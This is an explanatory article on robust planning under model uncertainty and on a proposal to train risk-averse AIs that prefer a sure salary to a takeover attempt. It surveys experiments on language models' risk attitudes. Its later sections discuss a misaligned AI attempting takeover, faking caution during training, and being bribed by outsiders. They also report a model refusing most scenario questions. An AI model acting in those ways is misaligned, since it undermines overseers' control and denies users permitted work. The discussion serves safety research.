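| Approximate interval, errors in both directions | 97 |
| Approximate interval, low side only | 68 |

In larger problems, the data requirements grow quickly. Russel and Petrik (2019), in *Beyond Confidence Regions*, give the standard limit on the total absolute error in one action's probabilities as

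$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}\ln\frac{S A\, 2^S}{\delta}},$$

where $S$ is the number of states, $A$ is the number of actions, and $n$ is how often the data contains that action in that state. The $2^S$ is there because the bound covers every possible group of next states. With 5 actions and 10 states, getting every probability within 0.10 takes about 690 observations of each action in each state. With 100 states it takes about 3,900.

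Russel and Petrik argue that such sets are larger than they need to be. A region that contains the true model with 95% confidence gives bounds on every quantity the planner could calculate from the model, but the planner needs a bound only on the policy's expected return. Suppose ten independent quantities are uncertain, with roughly normal errors. A round 95% region then extends about 4.3 standard errors in every direction, while a 95% lower bound on one particular average is only about 1.6 standard errors below the estimate.

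The planner can't identify which average matters until it has solved the problem, so Russel and Petrik's method starts with a guess at the value of each state and builds small sets that are safe for that guess. It then solves the robust problem, adds the resulting values to its list of guesses, and rebuilds the sets. It repeats this until the sets are safe for the values they produce. The loop may never finish, so after 100 rounds the program falls back on an ordinary Bayesian confidence region.

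In tests on two small MDPs, the new sets produced guaranteed returns closer to the best achievable return than the standard sets did. No robust method's actual return fell below its guarantee, although the confidence level allowed for some failures, so even the new sets were probably too large. The tests measured how accurate the guarantees were, not how much reward the policies earned. The method also needs a prior distribution over models and more computation.

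### Minimax regret

Worst-case planning can base a decision entirely on conditions where the choice hardly matters. Suppose plan A earns 100 in clear weather and 1 in a storm, while plan B earns 50 and 2. A worst-case planner picks B, giving up 50 in clear weather to gain 1 in a storm.

Regret measures each policy against what was possible under the same conditions. *Optimizing Minimax Regret in Uncertain MDPs with Small Sets of Policies* (2026) defines the regret of policy $\pi$ in an MDP $M$ as

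$$\mathrm{reg}(M,\pi) = V^*(M) - V(M,\pi),$$

where $V^*(M)$ is the value of the best policy for $M$. A minimax-regret planner picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In the weather example it picks A, which has a largest regret of 1, compared with 50 for B. *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012) calls this a more intuitive measure of performance than the worst-case value.

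In the running example, minimax regret favours the gamble.

| Choice | Regret if the chance is 0.35 | Regret if the chance is 0.65 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure option | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Gamble | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Gamble with probability 5/6 | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |

Randomising between the options lowers the maximum regret here, though it did not improve the worst-case value. *Randomized Minmax Regret for Combinatorial Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2014) shows that, for a broad class of problems, allowing randomisation never raises the lowest achievable regret.

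The top of the range now matters as much as the bottom. A planner that can't randomise compares the sure 40 with the gamble's value at the midpoint of the range. If the range extends equally far on both sides of the best estimate, the planner makes the same choice as an ordinary planner, however wide the range is. A lopsided range can change the choice. For example, if the chance of winning could be anywhere from 0.20 to 0.55, the midpoint is 0.375 and the planner takes the 40.

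Another objection is that adding an option the planner doesn't take can change its choice between the others. Suppose the opposite bet, which pays 100 when the gamble pays nothing, becomes available, and the planner still can't randomise. If the gamble's chance of winning is 0.35, the opposite bet is worth 65, so the gamble's largest regret rises from 5 to 30. The sure option's largest regret stays at 25, so the planner switches from the gamble to the sure 40. A worst-case planner that can't randomise never does this, because it scores each option separately.

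Regret is also hard to calculate over many steps, because the same model must determine both the policy's return and the return of the best alternative. Engelen, Junges and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Policy Portfolios for Robust Markov Decision Processes*, prove that even checking a given policy's largest regret is coNP-hard with sa-rectangular sets, so a fast general method is unlikely. The gap between two policies may also be largest under a model that is not extreme. In one of the paper's examples, two policies are equally good when an unknown probability is 0 or 1, and they differ most when that probability is about 0.54.

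*Minimax Regret Optimisation for Robust Planning in Uncertain Markov Decision Processes* (2020) notes that a mixed-integer program can find the best policy exactly if the planner considers only policies that never randomise and depend only on the current state. Such programs combine continuous quantities with yes-or-no choices and can take very long to solve on large problems. The thesis *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, which includes the paper, describes a dynamic programming method as exact when the uncertainties are independent. Given the hardness result, such a method presumably can't be both exact and fast on every problem.

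### Giving the models probabilities

A planner can use its estimates of how likely each model is. If it treats every chance from 0.35 to 0.65 as equally likely, the gamble's average payoff is equally likely to be anywhere from 35 to 65.

Delage and Mannor proposed ranking policies by a percentile of that distribution. Their planner looks for the policy with the highest value $y$ that satisfies

$$\Pr\nolimits_{P}\big(R(\pi,P) \ge y\big) \ge 1-\varepsilon,$$

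where the probability is over models and $R(\pi,P)$ is the policy's expected return under model $P$. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.1, the gamble is worth 38 and the planner takes the sure 40. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, it is worth 41 and the planner gambles. The switch comes at one sixth. *Risk Aversion to Parameter Uncertainty in Markov Decision Processes* (2019), which applies the idea to disaster relief, notes that demanding complete confidence turns it back into worst-case planning.

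A percentile does not measure how bad the values below it are. Suppose another gamble has an average payoff of 41 in 95% of models and 0 in the rest. At the 10th percentile it is worth 41, so the planner prefers it to the sure 40. But its average over all the models is only 38.95, and it has a 5% chance of being worthless.

Soft-robust planning usually avoids this problem by applying a risk measure such as CVaR to the models. The planner averages the policy's expected return over the worst models, up to a chosen fraction of them all. Over the worst 10%, the doubtful gamble is worth 20.5, so the planner rejects it. In the running example, the gamble's average over the worst fraction $q$ of models is $35 + 15q$, so the planner gambles once $q$ exceeds one third.

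| Rule for the running example | Gamble is worth | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Worst model | 35 | sure option |
| 10th percentile of models | 38 | sure option |
| Average of the worst 20% of models | 38 | sure option |
| 20th percentile of models | 41 | gamble |
| Average of the worst half of models | 42.5 | gamble |
| Average of all models | 50 | gamble |

These answers depend on the probabilities assigned to the models as well as the range. If the chance is either 0.35 or 0.65, with equal probability, the average over all models is still 50. But the 20th percentile falls to 35, and the soft-robust planner gambles only if its average, starting from the worst models, covers more than 60% of them.

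The method in Xu and Mannor's *Distributionally Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2010) needs less information. The planner considers every distribution over models that fits what it knows, and plans for the worst one. Suppose it knows that the chance of winning is between 0.35 and 0.65, and that there is at least a 60% probability that it is between 0.45 and 0.55. The worst distribution puts 60% on 0.45 and 40% on 0.35, so the gamble is worth 0.6 × 45 + 0.4 × 35 = 41, and the planner gambles. Xu and Mannor show that this problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP with a single, adjusted uncertainty set, which a planner can solve in polynomial time under mild conditions.

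Percentile planning is much harder. The survey *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) explains that Delage and Mannor's problem is NP-hard in general, but can be solved efficiently when only the rewards are uncertain and beliefs about them are normally distributed. When the probabilities are uncertain, they approximate the solution using Dirichlet distributions, a standard way to describe beliefs about unknown probabilities. The approximation error shrinks with the square root of the number of times the least-observed action has been observed.

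According to the survey, strict worst-case planning is also useless with a Dirichlet distribution, because the distribution never rules out any set of probabilities. Even after 400 plays of the gamble, half of them successful, a chance of winning close to zero would still be possible, so the gamble's worst-case value would be zero. A worst-case planner with such beliefs has to decide which models are too improbable to count.

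The survey describes a more tractable compromise proposed by Chen and Bowling. The planner draws $N$ models at random from its beliefs and averages a policy's return over the $k$ models in which that policy does worst. With ten draws from the even spread between 0.35 and 0.65, the gamble is worth about 39.1 on average if $k$ is 2, and about 40.5 if $k$ is 3. The planner can treat this as a game against an opponent that picks the models and approximate the best policy with game-solving algorithms.

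*Soft-Robust Algorithms for Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also describes its version of the soft-robust objective as NP-hard. It gives a mixed-integer program for small problems and approximates larger ones with a robust MDP.

### Why step-by-step planning allows so few rules

All of these rules are easy to apply to a single choice, but most of them have no Bellman equation for decisions over many steps, according to the theorem by Benyamine and colleagues.

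Their planner knows the rewards, discounts the future, and applies a risk measure to a policy's expected returns under the different models. The theorem assumes the following about the measure and the problem:

- The risk measure is law-invariant, so it depends only on the distribution of those returns.
- It is monotone, so a policy that does at least as well in every model never gets a lower score. It also doesn't give every policy the same score.
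- The uncertainties in different states are independent, and the set of possible models is convex.
- The Bellman equation uses the same risk measure at every step, needs only the current state, and works for every problem that meets these conditions.

The answer then depends on whether the unknown model stays the same.

| Unknown model | Rules with a Bellman equation |
|---|---|
| Fixed from the start | worst model, best model |
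| Drawn afresh at each step | worst model, best model, average over models |

Benyamine and colleagues also replace monotonicity with a continuity condition, under which small changes in the distribution of returns can change the score only slightly. This excludes the worst-model and best-model rules, because a tiny probability of a very bad or very good model can change their scores a lot. The average is the only rule that remains, and it does so only if the model changes at each step.

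The proof uses a small MDP to show that the risk measure must add up across independent uncertainties, which CVaR does not. Suppose a plan includes two gambles that each pay 100, and each gamble's chance of winning is independently either 0.35 or 0.65, with equal probability. If the planner averages each gamble separately over the worst half of the models, each is worth 35, for a total of 70. But both chances are low in only a quarter of the combinations, so the total is worth 85 over the worst half of the combinations. If the alternative were a sure 80, the planner would take it under the first calculation and gamble under the second.

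The measure must also scale with the rewards, which rules out the entropic measure. The plain average meets both requirements but still fails when the model is fixed. In an example from Benyamine and colleagues, a process pays 1 at each step and then continues with an unknown chance that is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. With a discount factor of one half, the process is worth 1.386 on average. Substituting that value into the right side of a Bellman equation that uses the average chance gives only 1.347. The result is too low because the equation doesn't account for the fact that the unknown chance is probably high if the process has already continued several times.

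A planner can still use the rules that the theorem excludes, but it needs another method. It can add information to the state, such as a deviation budget or, for CVaR, a shortfall target. It can apply a risk measure separately at each step, though this makes the overall score harder to interpret. Or it can improve a policy directly by gradient descent, in small steps that raise its score. That may not find the best policy, and the best policy might also need to depend on the history.

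*RASR* (Hau, Petrik and colleagues, 2022) changes the objective instead. It applies the entropic risk measure to the uncertainty about the model and the randomness within each model, and assumes that the model changes independently at each step. A Bellman equation holds if the planner multiplies its risk-aversion coefficient by the discount factor after every step. The best policy can be deterministic, but it may depend on the time as well as the state.

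Because of this simplicity, the planner can't show the extra caution about unknown odds that people show with Ellsberg's urns. Hau and colleagues prove that it behaves exactly like a risk-averse planner that treats the average model as correct. In the running example, it would treat an unknown chance with an average of one half just like a known chance of one half, though it may be cautious about both.

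### Improving on a trusted policy

Sometimes a hospital or company already has a policy that works reasonably well, and wants a new one only if it is sure to be at least as good. Petrik, Ghavamzadeh and Chow (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, compare every candidate with this baseline $\pi_B$ under the same model:

$$\max_\pi \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} \big(R(\pi,P) - R(\pi_B,P)\big).$$

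The result can't be negative, because keeping the baseline gives zero. So if the true model is in the set, the new policy is at least as good as the baseline.

In the running example, the planner keeps whichever policy it already has as its baseline. Switching from the sure 40 to the gamble could lose 5, and switching from the gamble to the sure 40 could lose 25. Mixing the two doesn't guarantee an improvement either. Keeping the baseline is sensible when an untested change is hard to justify, but the choice may then depend on which policy came first.

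The rule is less cautious than the usual safety test, which accepts a new policy only if its worst case beats the baseline's best case. Suppose the gamble's prize rises from 100 to 110, with the same unknown chance of winning. The new gamble is better by at least 3.5 in every model, but the usual test rejects it because its worst case is 38.5 and the old gamble's best case is 65. Petrik and colleagues give a similar example in which both policies pass through the same uncertain state, worth either 10 or −10, and the new policy always earns 1 more.

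The safest improvement may require randomising. In another of their examples, the baseline earns 2 under one model and 1 under the other. One alternative earns 3 and 1, and a second earns 2 under both. Neither guarantees an improvement, since each only matches the baseline under one model. Choosing between them with a fair coin earns 0.5 more than the baseline on average under both models.

Petrik and colleagues state that the problem is NP-hard even with sa-rectangular sets. Engelen and colleagues found that the original proof relied on an extra restriction on the policies, and gave a proof without it. The problem becomes an ordinary robust MDP if the planner knows exactly what the baseline's actions do. Petrik and colleagues therefore suggest treating those actions as known, which is reasonable when the data comes from running the baseline. The guarantee then depends on how accurate that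 assumption is.

They tested this shortcut on a simulated website that tries to keep its customers satisfied, and averaged the results over 40 runs. When data was scarce, it did significantly better than the alternatives by keeping the baseline where the model was poor and changing it where the model was good. The ordinary planner sometimes did much worse than the baseline. The shortcut also did best in most cases in an energy-trading test with a battery, but that result is an average of only five runs.

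### Breaking ties between robust policies

A more modest change is to keep the best worst-case value and improve results in other models only where this doesn't lower that value. *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* calls a policy best-effort if no other policy does at least as well in every model and better in at least one. The paper proves that there is always a best-effort policy with the best worst-case value.

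If several policies still tie on their best cases, the algorithm compares how fast their values change as the probabilities move from the worst model towards the best one.

Ordinary robust planners can easily choose a dominated policy. In one experiment, an agent crosses a slippery grid and has two ways of moving in each direction. One slips with a known probability, and the other slips with an unknown probability that is no higher. Both have the same worst case, but the second is better because it may slip less often. PRISM, a popular program for solving MDPs, tended to pick whichever action came first in its list. It chose the better action in about 21% to 23% of states when that action was listed second, and in 85% to 90% when it was listed first. With the tie-break, it always chose the better action and took less than twice as long to run.

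The tie-break makes no difference to the running example, where the worst-case values are 40 and 35. Even if the sure option were worth only 35.01, the planner would take it and give up a gamble worth 50 on the best estimate. The paper suggests extending the method to policies whose worst-case value is close to the highest available. That would make the planner less cautious, but someone would have to decide how much of the guarantee to give up.

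### Keeping several policies ready

All the rules so far make the planner settle on one policy before it knows the true model. Engelen and colleagues instead prepare a small portfolio of policies in advance and choose among them as evidence comes in. They measure a portfolio by its largest regret, assuming the planner always uses the portfolio's best policy for the true model.

Their example is a machine part with an unknown amount of slip $p$ between 0 and 1. The planner chooses a setting $c$ in steps of 1/8, and the part works with probability $1-(p-c)^2$. If the planner can keep only one setting, the best choice is 1/2, which has a maximum regret of 1/4. A portfolio of 0, 1/2 and 1 lowers this to 1/16, and adding 1/4 and 3/4 lowers it to 1/64.

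Finding the best small portfolio of policies is at least as hard as finding the single policy that minimizes regret, and even checking a given portfolio is difficult in general. Engelen and colleagues offer a practical method that doesn't guarantee the best portfolio. It divides the uncertainty set into cells, finds a good policy for each cell, and tests every policy on all the cells. It then groups policies with similar patterns of regret to get a portfolio of the desired size. Once the planner is running, it chooses among these policies optimistically, picking the one whose confidence interval has the highest upper bound.

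In the running example, a portfolio containing the sure option and the gamble has a regret of zero, because one of them is always best. This figure excludes the reward lost while finding out which one. If the gamble's chance of success is 0.35, a simple optimistic planner would need roughly 350 plays to give up on it, losing about 1,750 in reward. If the planner can choose only once, the portfolio doesn't help, because the planner must decide without any evidence from earlier plays.

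## Do language models take the sure payment, and can they be trained to?

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill argue that companies should make their AI systems safer by training them to take a sure $40 over an even chance of $100. They expect that such a system would also take a modest salary over a risky attempt to seize power.

The proposal is about risk aversion, not worst-case planning. The AI has a single probability estimate for each outcome, and each extra dollar is worth less to it than the last. Nearly all the experiments below also give the model exact probabilities, so they measure its attitude to risk rather than ambiguity.

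### Paying an AI not to rebel

Suppose an AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues a goal its developers didn't intend, such as making paperclips. It thinks an attempt to take over the world has a 50% chance of success. If it values every unit of resources equally, its developers would have to offer it more than half of all resources to prevent the attempt. They would be unwilling to give up that much, and the AI might not believe the offer.

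Thornley and MacAskill therefore recommend aiming for the utility function

$$u(w) = 1 - e^{-\alpha w},$$

where $w$ is the AI's wealth in dollars. This is the exponential utility described earlier, and economists call the attitude constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA. With $\alpha$ at 0.01, the gamble on $100 is worth about $38 to the AI, so it takes the $40.

This utility can never exceed 1, so owning the universe is worth barely more to the AI than owning $1,000. Let $p$ be the chance that a rebellion succeeds, and $q$ the chance that the developers pay the promised sum $x$ if the AI cooperates. A failed rebellion or a broken promise leaves the AI with nothing. It then prefers to cooperate if $q(1-e^{-\alpha x})$ is greater than $p$. When $q$ is greater than $p$, this means

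$$x > \frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\frac{q}{q-p}.$$

If a rebellion has an even chance of success and $\alpha$ is 0.01, the developers need to offer the following amounts.

| Chance of payment, in the AI's view | Smallest sufficient offer |
|---|---|
| 100% | $70 |
| 75% | $110 |
| 60% | $180 |
| 51% | $394 |
| 50% or less | no offer is enough |

The $394 is Thornley and MacAskill's example. For an AI that discounts future payments by 10% a year, it equals a wage of about 10 cents a day. They suggest paying many times more, in case the developers have misjudged the AI's attitudes. An AI with an $\alpha$ of 0.000001 would need about $3.94 million, or $1,000 a day, which they think could still be affordable for a very capable system.

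An AI can also be too risk-averse. In another of their examples, the AI can either cooperate for a 51% chance of $394 or try to steal $10 with a 99% chance of success. It cooperates when $\alpha$ is 0.01, but tries to steal the $10 once $\alpha$ exceeds about 0.07.

### Why they chose this utility function

An AI with CARA makes the same choices whether it owns nothing or a billion dollars, because extra wealth scales the differences in utility between its options by the same factor. It therefore doesn't become bolder as it saves its wages, and trainers can tell which answer to reward without knowing what it already has or expects to receive. Risk neutrality is the only other attitude to risk that makes choices independent of wealth.

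An AI with CARA still takes the sure payment when the gamble is repeated, unlike the CVaR planner described earlier, which refused one gamble but accepted a hundred together. For an AI with CARA, the values of independent gambles add up, so a hundred gambles are worth about $3,800 to it, less than the sure $4,000. Thornley and MacAskill add that these preferences satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, so nobody could exploit the AI with the usual sequences of losing trades. They conclude that a sophisticated AI would have little reason to abandon its risk aversion, however odd it looks to people.

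### Objections to the proposal

The payments can't restrain an AI that is almost certain to succeed at a takeover. Thornley and MacAskill accept this, but hope that weaker AIs would come first and sell useful services, such as admitting that they are misaligned or doing safety research. In the online discussion of *Risk-Averse AIs*, a commenter named Ryan worries that cautious AIs would take deals, or do nothing, until a later takeover was more likely to succeed. If bolder AIs tried early and failed, people would at least have strong evidence of the danger.

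Thornley replies that an AI would attempt a takeover only if it had some real chance of success, so developers would have to risk a successful takeover to get the evidence. They could instead give a risk-averse AI $100, tell it to donate the money to a particular charity, and see whether it spends the money on something else. Ryan still thinks a failed takeover would convince more people, which seems right, since a company could dismiss a misspent $100 as a glitch. But overall, Ryan guesses that risk-averse AIs would be better than risk-neutral ones if developers could choose.

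Another critic, Alex Mallen, argues that payment can only buy work as good as the developers can measure. This matters most in safety research, where a bad plan may look sound. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying a bonus later, once someone can judge the work. An offer of $394 now would have to rise to about $633 if the AI had to wait five years. They also stress that the AI would be cautious only with its own money. A hedge fund trader may dislike personal risk, but the fund can design bonuses that lead the trader to take risks with the fund's money.

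If an AI's developers can pay it cheaply, so can anyone else. However, once the sums reach a few hundred dollars, such an AI cares much more about whether it will be paid than about how much. If it thinks its developers have a 51% chance of paying it $394 and an outsider has a 50% chance of paying, it stays with the developers even if the outsider offers the universe. The AI may also suspect that the outsider's offer is a test. But this protection depends on the AI trusting its developers more than the outsider, and an outsider with a better reputation could win it over with a small sum.

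Ryan considers generalisation the most important disagreement. Developers can't safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so they have to train it on small gambles and hope that the caution carries over. A misaligned AI might also pretend to be cautious during training. Thornley and MacAskill answer that risk aversion is a fairly simple trait, which training might instil before the AI can deceive anyone. It is also a broad target, since an AI with the wrong goal and the wrong $\alpha$ could still prefer the salary. These arguments are reasons to run experiments, but not to rely on the method yet.

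### What models choose without special training

*Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measured the risk attitudes of existing language models. In one test, a model chose between a sure amount and a gamble with even chances of paying 20 tokens or nothing. The sure amount ranged from 5 to 15 tokens, and the model faced each choice 50 times. The researchers estimated the model's certainty equivalent from the sure amount at which it switched from the gamble to the sure payment.

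A risk-neutral model gambles rather than take a guaranteed 9 tokens but may take 10, so its estimate is about 9.5. The table gives the results for OpenAI's full-size models. The third column shows these results multiplied by five to match the running example, assuming that larger payments wouldn't change the models' attitude to risk.

| Model | Certainty equivalent, in tokens | Value of the gamble on 100 | Choice against a sure 40 |
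|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 7.57 | 38 | sure option |
| GPT-5.1 | 9.29 | 46 | gamble |
| GPT-5.6 | 9.49 | 47 | gamble |

GPT-4.1's valuation of the gamble happens to be almost exactly what Thornley and MacAskill want, but its successors have moved closer to risk neutrality. The smaller OpenAI models changed less regularly and ended up within half a token of the risk-neutral value.

Newer models from several companies seem to calculate the averages and pick the higher one. Older models usually calculated the averages correctly too, but more often chose based on details of the story instead. Among answers that chose the higher average, the share that didn't use those details rose from 35% for GPT-4o to 93% for GPT-5.6. This evidence comes from the models' written explanations, which may not reflect how they chose.

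Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 is an exception. Its certainty equivalent was 9.10 tokens when it chose for itself and 7.98 when it chose for a person. On the running example's scale, 7.98 is almost exactly 40, so the model would be close to indifferent. GPT-5.6 gave the same answers whoever would receive the tokens. Opus 5 was also the least consistent of four leading models when the researchers repeated or reworded the questions. (The paper's text calls it the most stable, but the numbers are spreads, so a higher number means less stability.)

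Opus 5 was strongly cautious in six of thirteen more realistic scenarios. In one, an AI could make 14 of every 100 decisions without human review, or take a gamble with an even chance of 80 or 10. Opus 5 chose the guaranteed 14, although the gamble averages 45. Its stated reasons were that it didn't value independence for its own sake and that oversight catches its mistakes. That isn't really risk aversion, because a model with no preference for more autonomy has no reason to gamble for it. Mikaelson and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish disliking risk from placing little value on the prize.

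The main analysis excludes the newer Claude Opus 5.5 because it refused to answer so often, in 70% of the scenarios about AI and 33% of those about people. Its refusals seem to depend more on the wording than on the decision, since it refused the autonomy question 89% of the time when the gamble came first and 1% when the sure option did.

Higher stakes made the leading models more cautious. Each gamble paid either 50% more or 50% less than its average. As that average rose from $10 to $10 million, Claude Sonnet 5's discount for risk grew from about 10% to 24%, and GPT-5.6's grew from zero to about 8%. The discount of an AI with CARA and an $\alpha$ of 0.01 would grow from about 1% to 50%, the largest possible with these payments. Even a 24% discount would be far too small for the proposal, because half the universe less 24% is still an enormous amount.

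*AI as Decision-Maker* (Ouyang, Yun and Zheng, 2025) studied 50 models and found that tuning them to be harmless, helpful and honest made them more risk-averse. This is compatible with the drift towards neutrality, since successive generations differ in much more than this kind of tuning. The finding suggests that developers can change a model's attitude to risk, and may already be doing so unintentionally.

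### Training on small gambles

Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, tested whether caution learned at low stakes carries over to enormous ones. They trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on choices with prizes of up to $100. They then gave it hypothetical choices in which the riskier option could bring far more resources than the world economy contains. The safer option, "Cooperate", offered a better chance of a smaller prize.

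| Training method | How it works | Chose "Cooperate" |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 2% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | the model imitates worked answers | 70% |
| Tie training | the same, with some questions where the best options are equally good | 70% |
| Direct preference optimisation | the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers | 52% |
| Activation steering | researchers adjust the model's internal signals as it runs | 39% |

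This is a large effect for such simple training, and Zhang and colleagues found similar effects in two other sizes of Qwen and in models from Google and Meta. But the best versions still took the risky option about 30% of the time. If an AI faced five independent choices like this and took the safe option 70% of the time in each, it would take the safe option in all five only 17% of the time. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the method isn't yet a reliable failsafe.

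According to an earlier abstract of the same paper, the caution also carried over in part to GPU hours, lives saved and money for a user, and general ability didn't fall significantly. Caution with a user's money isn't clearly desirable. Thornley and MacAskill want an AI to be cautious with its own resources, but a user may want it to maximise the average return on theirs.

In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a "constitution", a list of first-person statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", along with the CARA formula. Some versions included the choice between $40 and the gamble on $100 as a worked example. A copy of the model with the constitution in its prompt acted as the teacher. The model being trained answered open-ended questions without seeing the constitution, and training made its word choices more like those the teacher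 would have made.

The models learned to handle menus of options with numerical chances, although none of the training questions took that form. Two Gemma models came close to matching their teachers, while two Qwen models improved much less. But when the researchers changed the format, for instance by making the model act through a software tool or by replacing numbers with words like "likely", the best Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for versions trained by Zhang and colleagues' methods. Those older methods did as well or better on Gemma.

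On all four models, statements in the constitution about what the model is like worked better than instructions for particular situations. Adding worked examples usually made the results worse.

The target AI should take a sure $39 over the gamble on $100 but should gamble if the sure payment is only $37. On test questions near thresholds like this, the larger Gemma model answered without calculating and was too cautious every time. It had apparently learned to prefer safety in general, which could lead to the petty theft that Thornley and MacAskill want to avoid.

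General knowledge scores barely changed, and the models' inclination to seek power rose or fell only slightly. But all four models came to favor earlier rewards more, which could undermine the plan to pay for safety research years later. If the AI discounted the future by 50% a year instead of 10%, the five-year bonus would have to be nearly $3,000 instead of $633. Dhoot and colleagues warn against using this training as a safety measure before researchers understand such side effects.

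These experiments also don't resolve Ryan's doubt, because the models had no real money at stake and no real opportunity to rebel, and the researchers didn't start with models that were secretly pursuing other goals.

### When the AI doubts the payment

Even when Dhoot and colleagues replaced numbers with words like "likely", they used a constitution to instruct the model to turn each word into a single number, whereas a worst-case planner would consider a range. None of these studies tests a worst-case planner, but the earlier calculation for a doubtful promise suggests how one would behave.

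Suppose the AI has the same utility function but judges each option by the worst model it considers plausible for that option. It estimates that a rebellion has a 0.5 chance of success, but the chance could be as low as 0.35. It estimates a 0.6 chance of being paid if it cooperates, but that could be as low as 0.3. An AI that uses its best estimates cooperates for $180. The worst-case AI values rebellion at 0.35 and cooperation at less than 0.3, whatever the developers offer, so it rebels.

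Worst-case planning can also help the developers. If the chance of payment is known to be 0.45, an AI that uses its best estimates rebels however much they offer, because it thinks a rebellion is more likely to succeed than the payment is to arrive. The worst-case AI compares 0.45 with 0.35, its worst-case chance of a successful rebellion, and cooperates for about $151. The AI's choice therefore depends on which of the two chances it is less sure about, and the developers can make the payment more certain by establishing a record of paying.

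Thornley and MacAskill recommend such a record for their own reasons. They say the most important step is to actually pay AIs, both during training and afterwards, and that small payments make a long record affordable. In the earlier example, 28 payments without a default made the doubtful promise acceptable. That record would be more than enough for the worst-case AI to cooperate here.

The record is less convincing for a bonus due many years later, when the company may have changed or disappeared. Developers also control almost everything an AI sees, so the AI may suspect the record is false. Thornley and MacAskill suggest public commitments, documents that are hard to fake, and a charitable trust with a legal duty to pay. They also want companies to set aside a channel in which they never make false offers, because a fake offer in a test could make AIs doubt the real ones.
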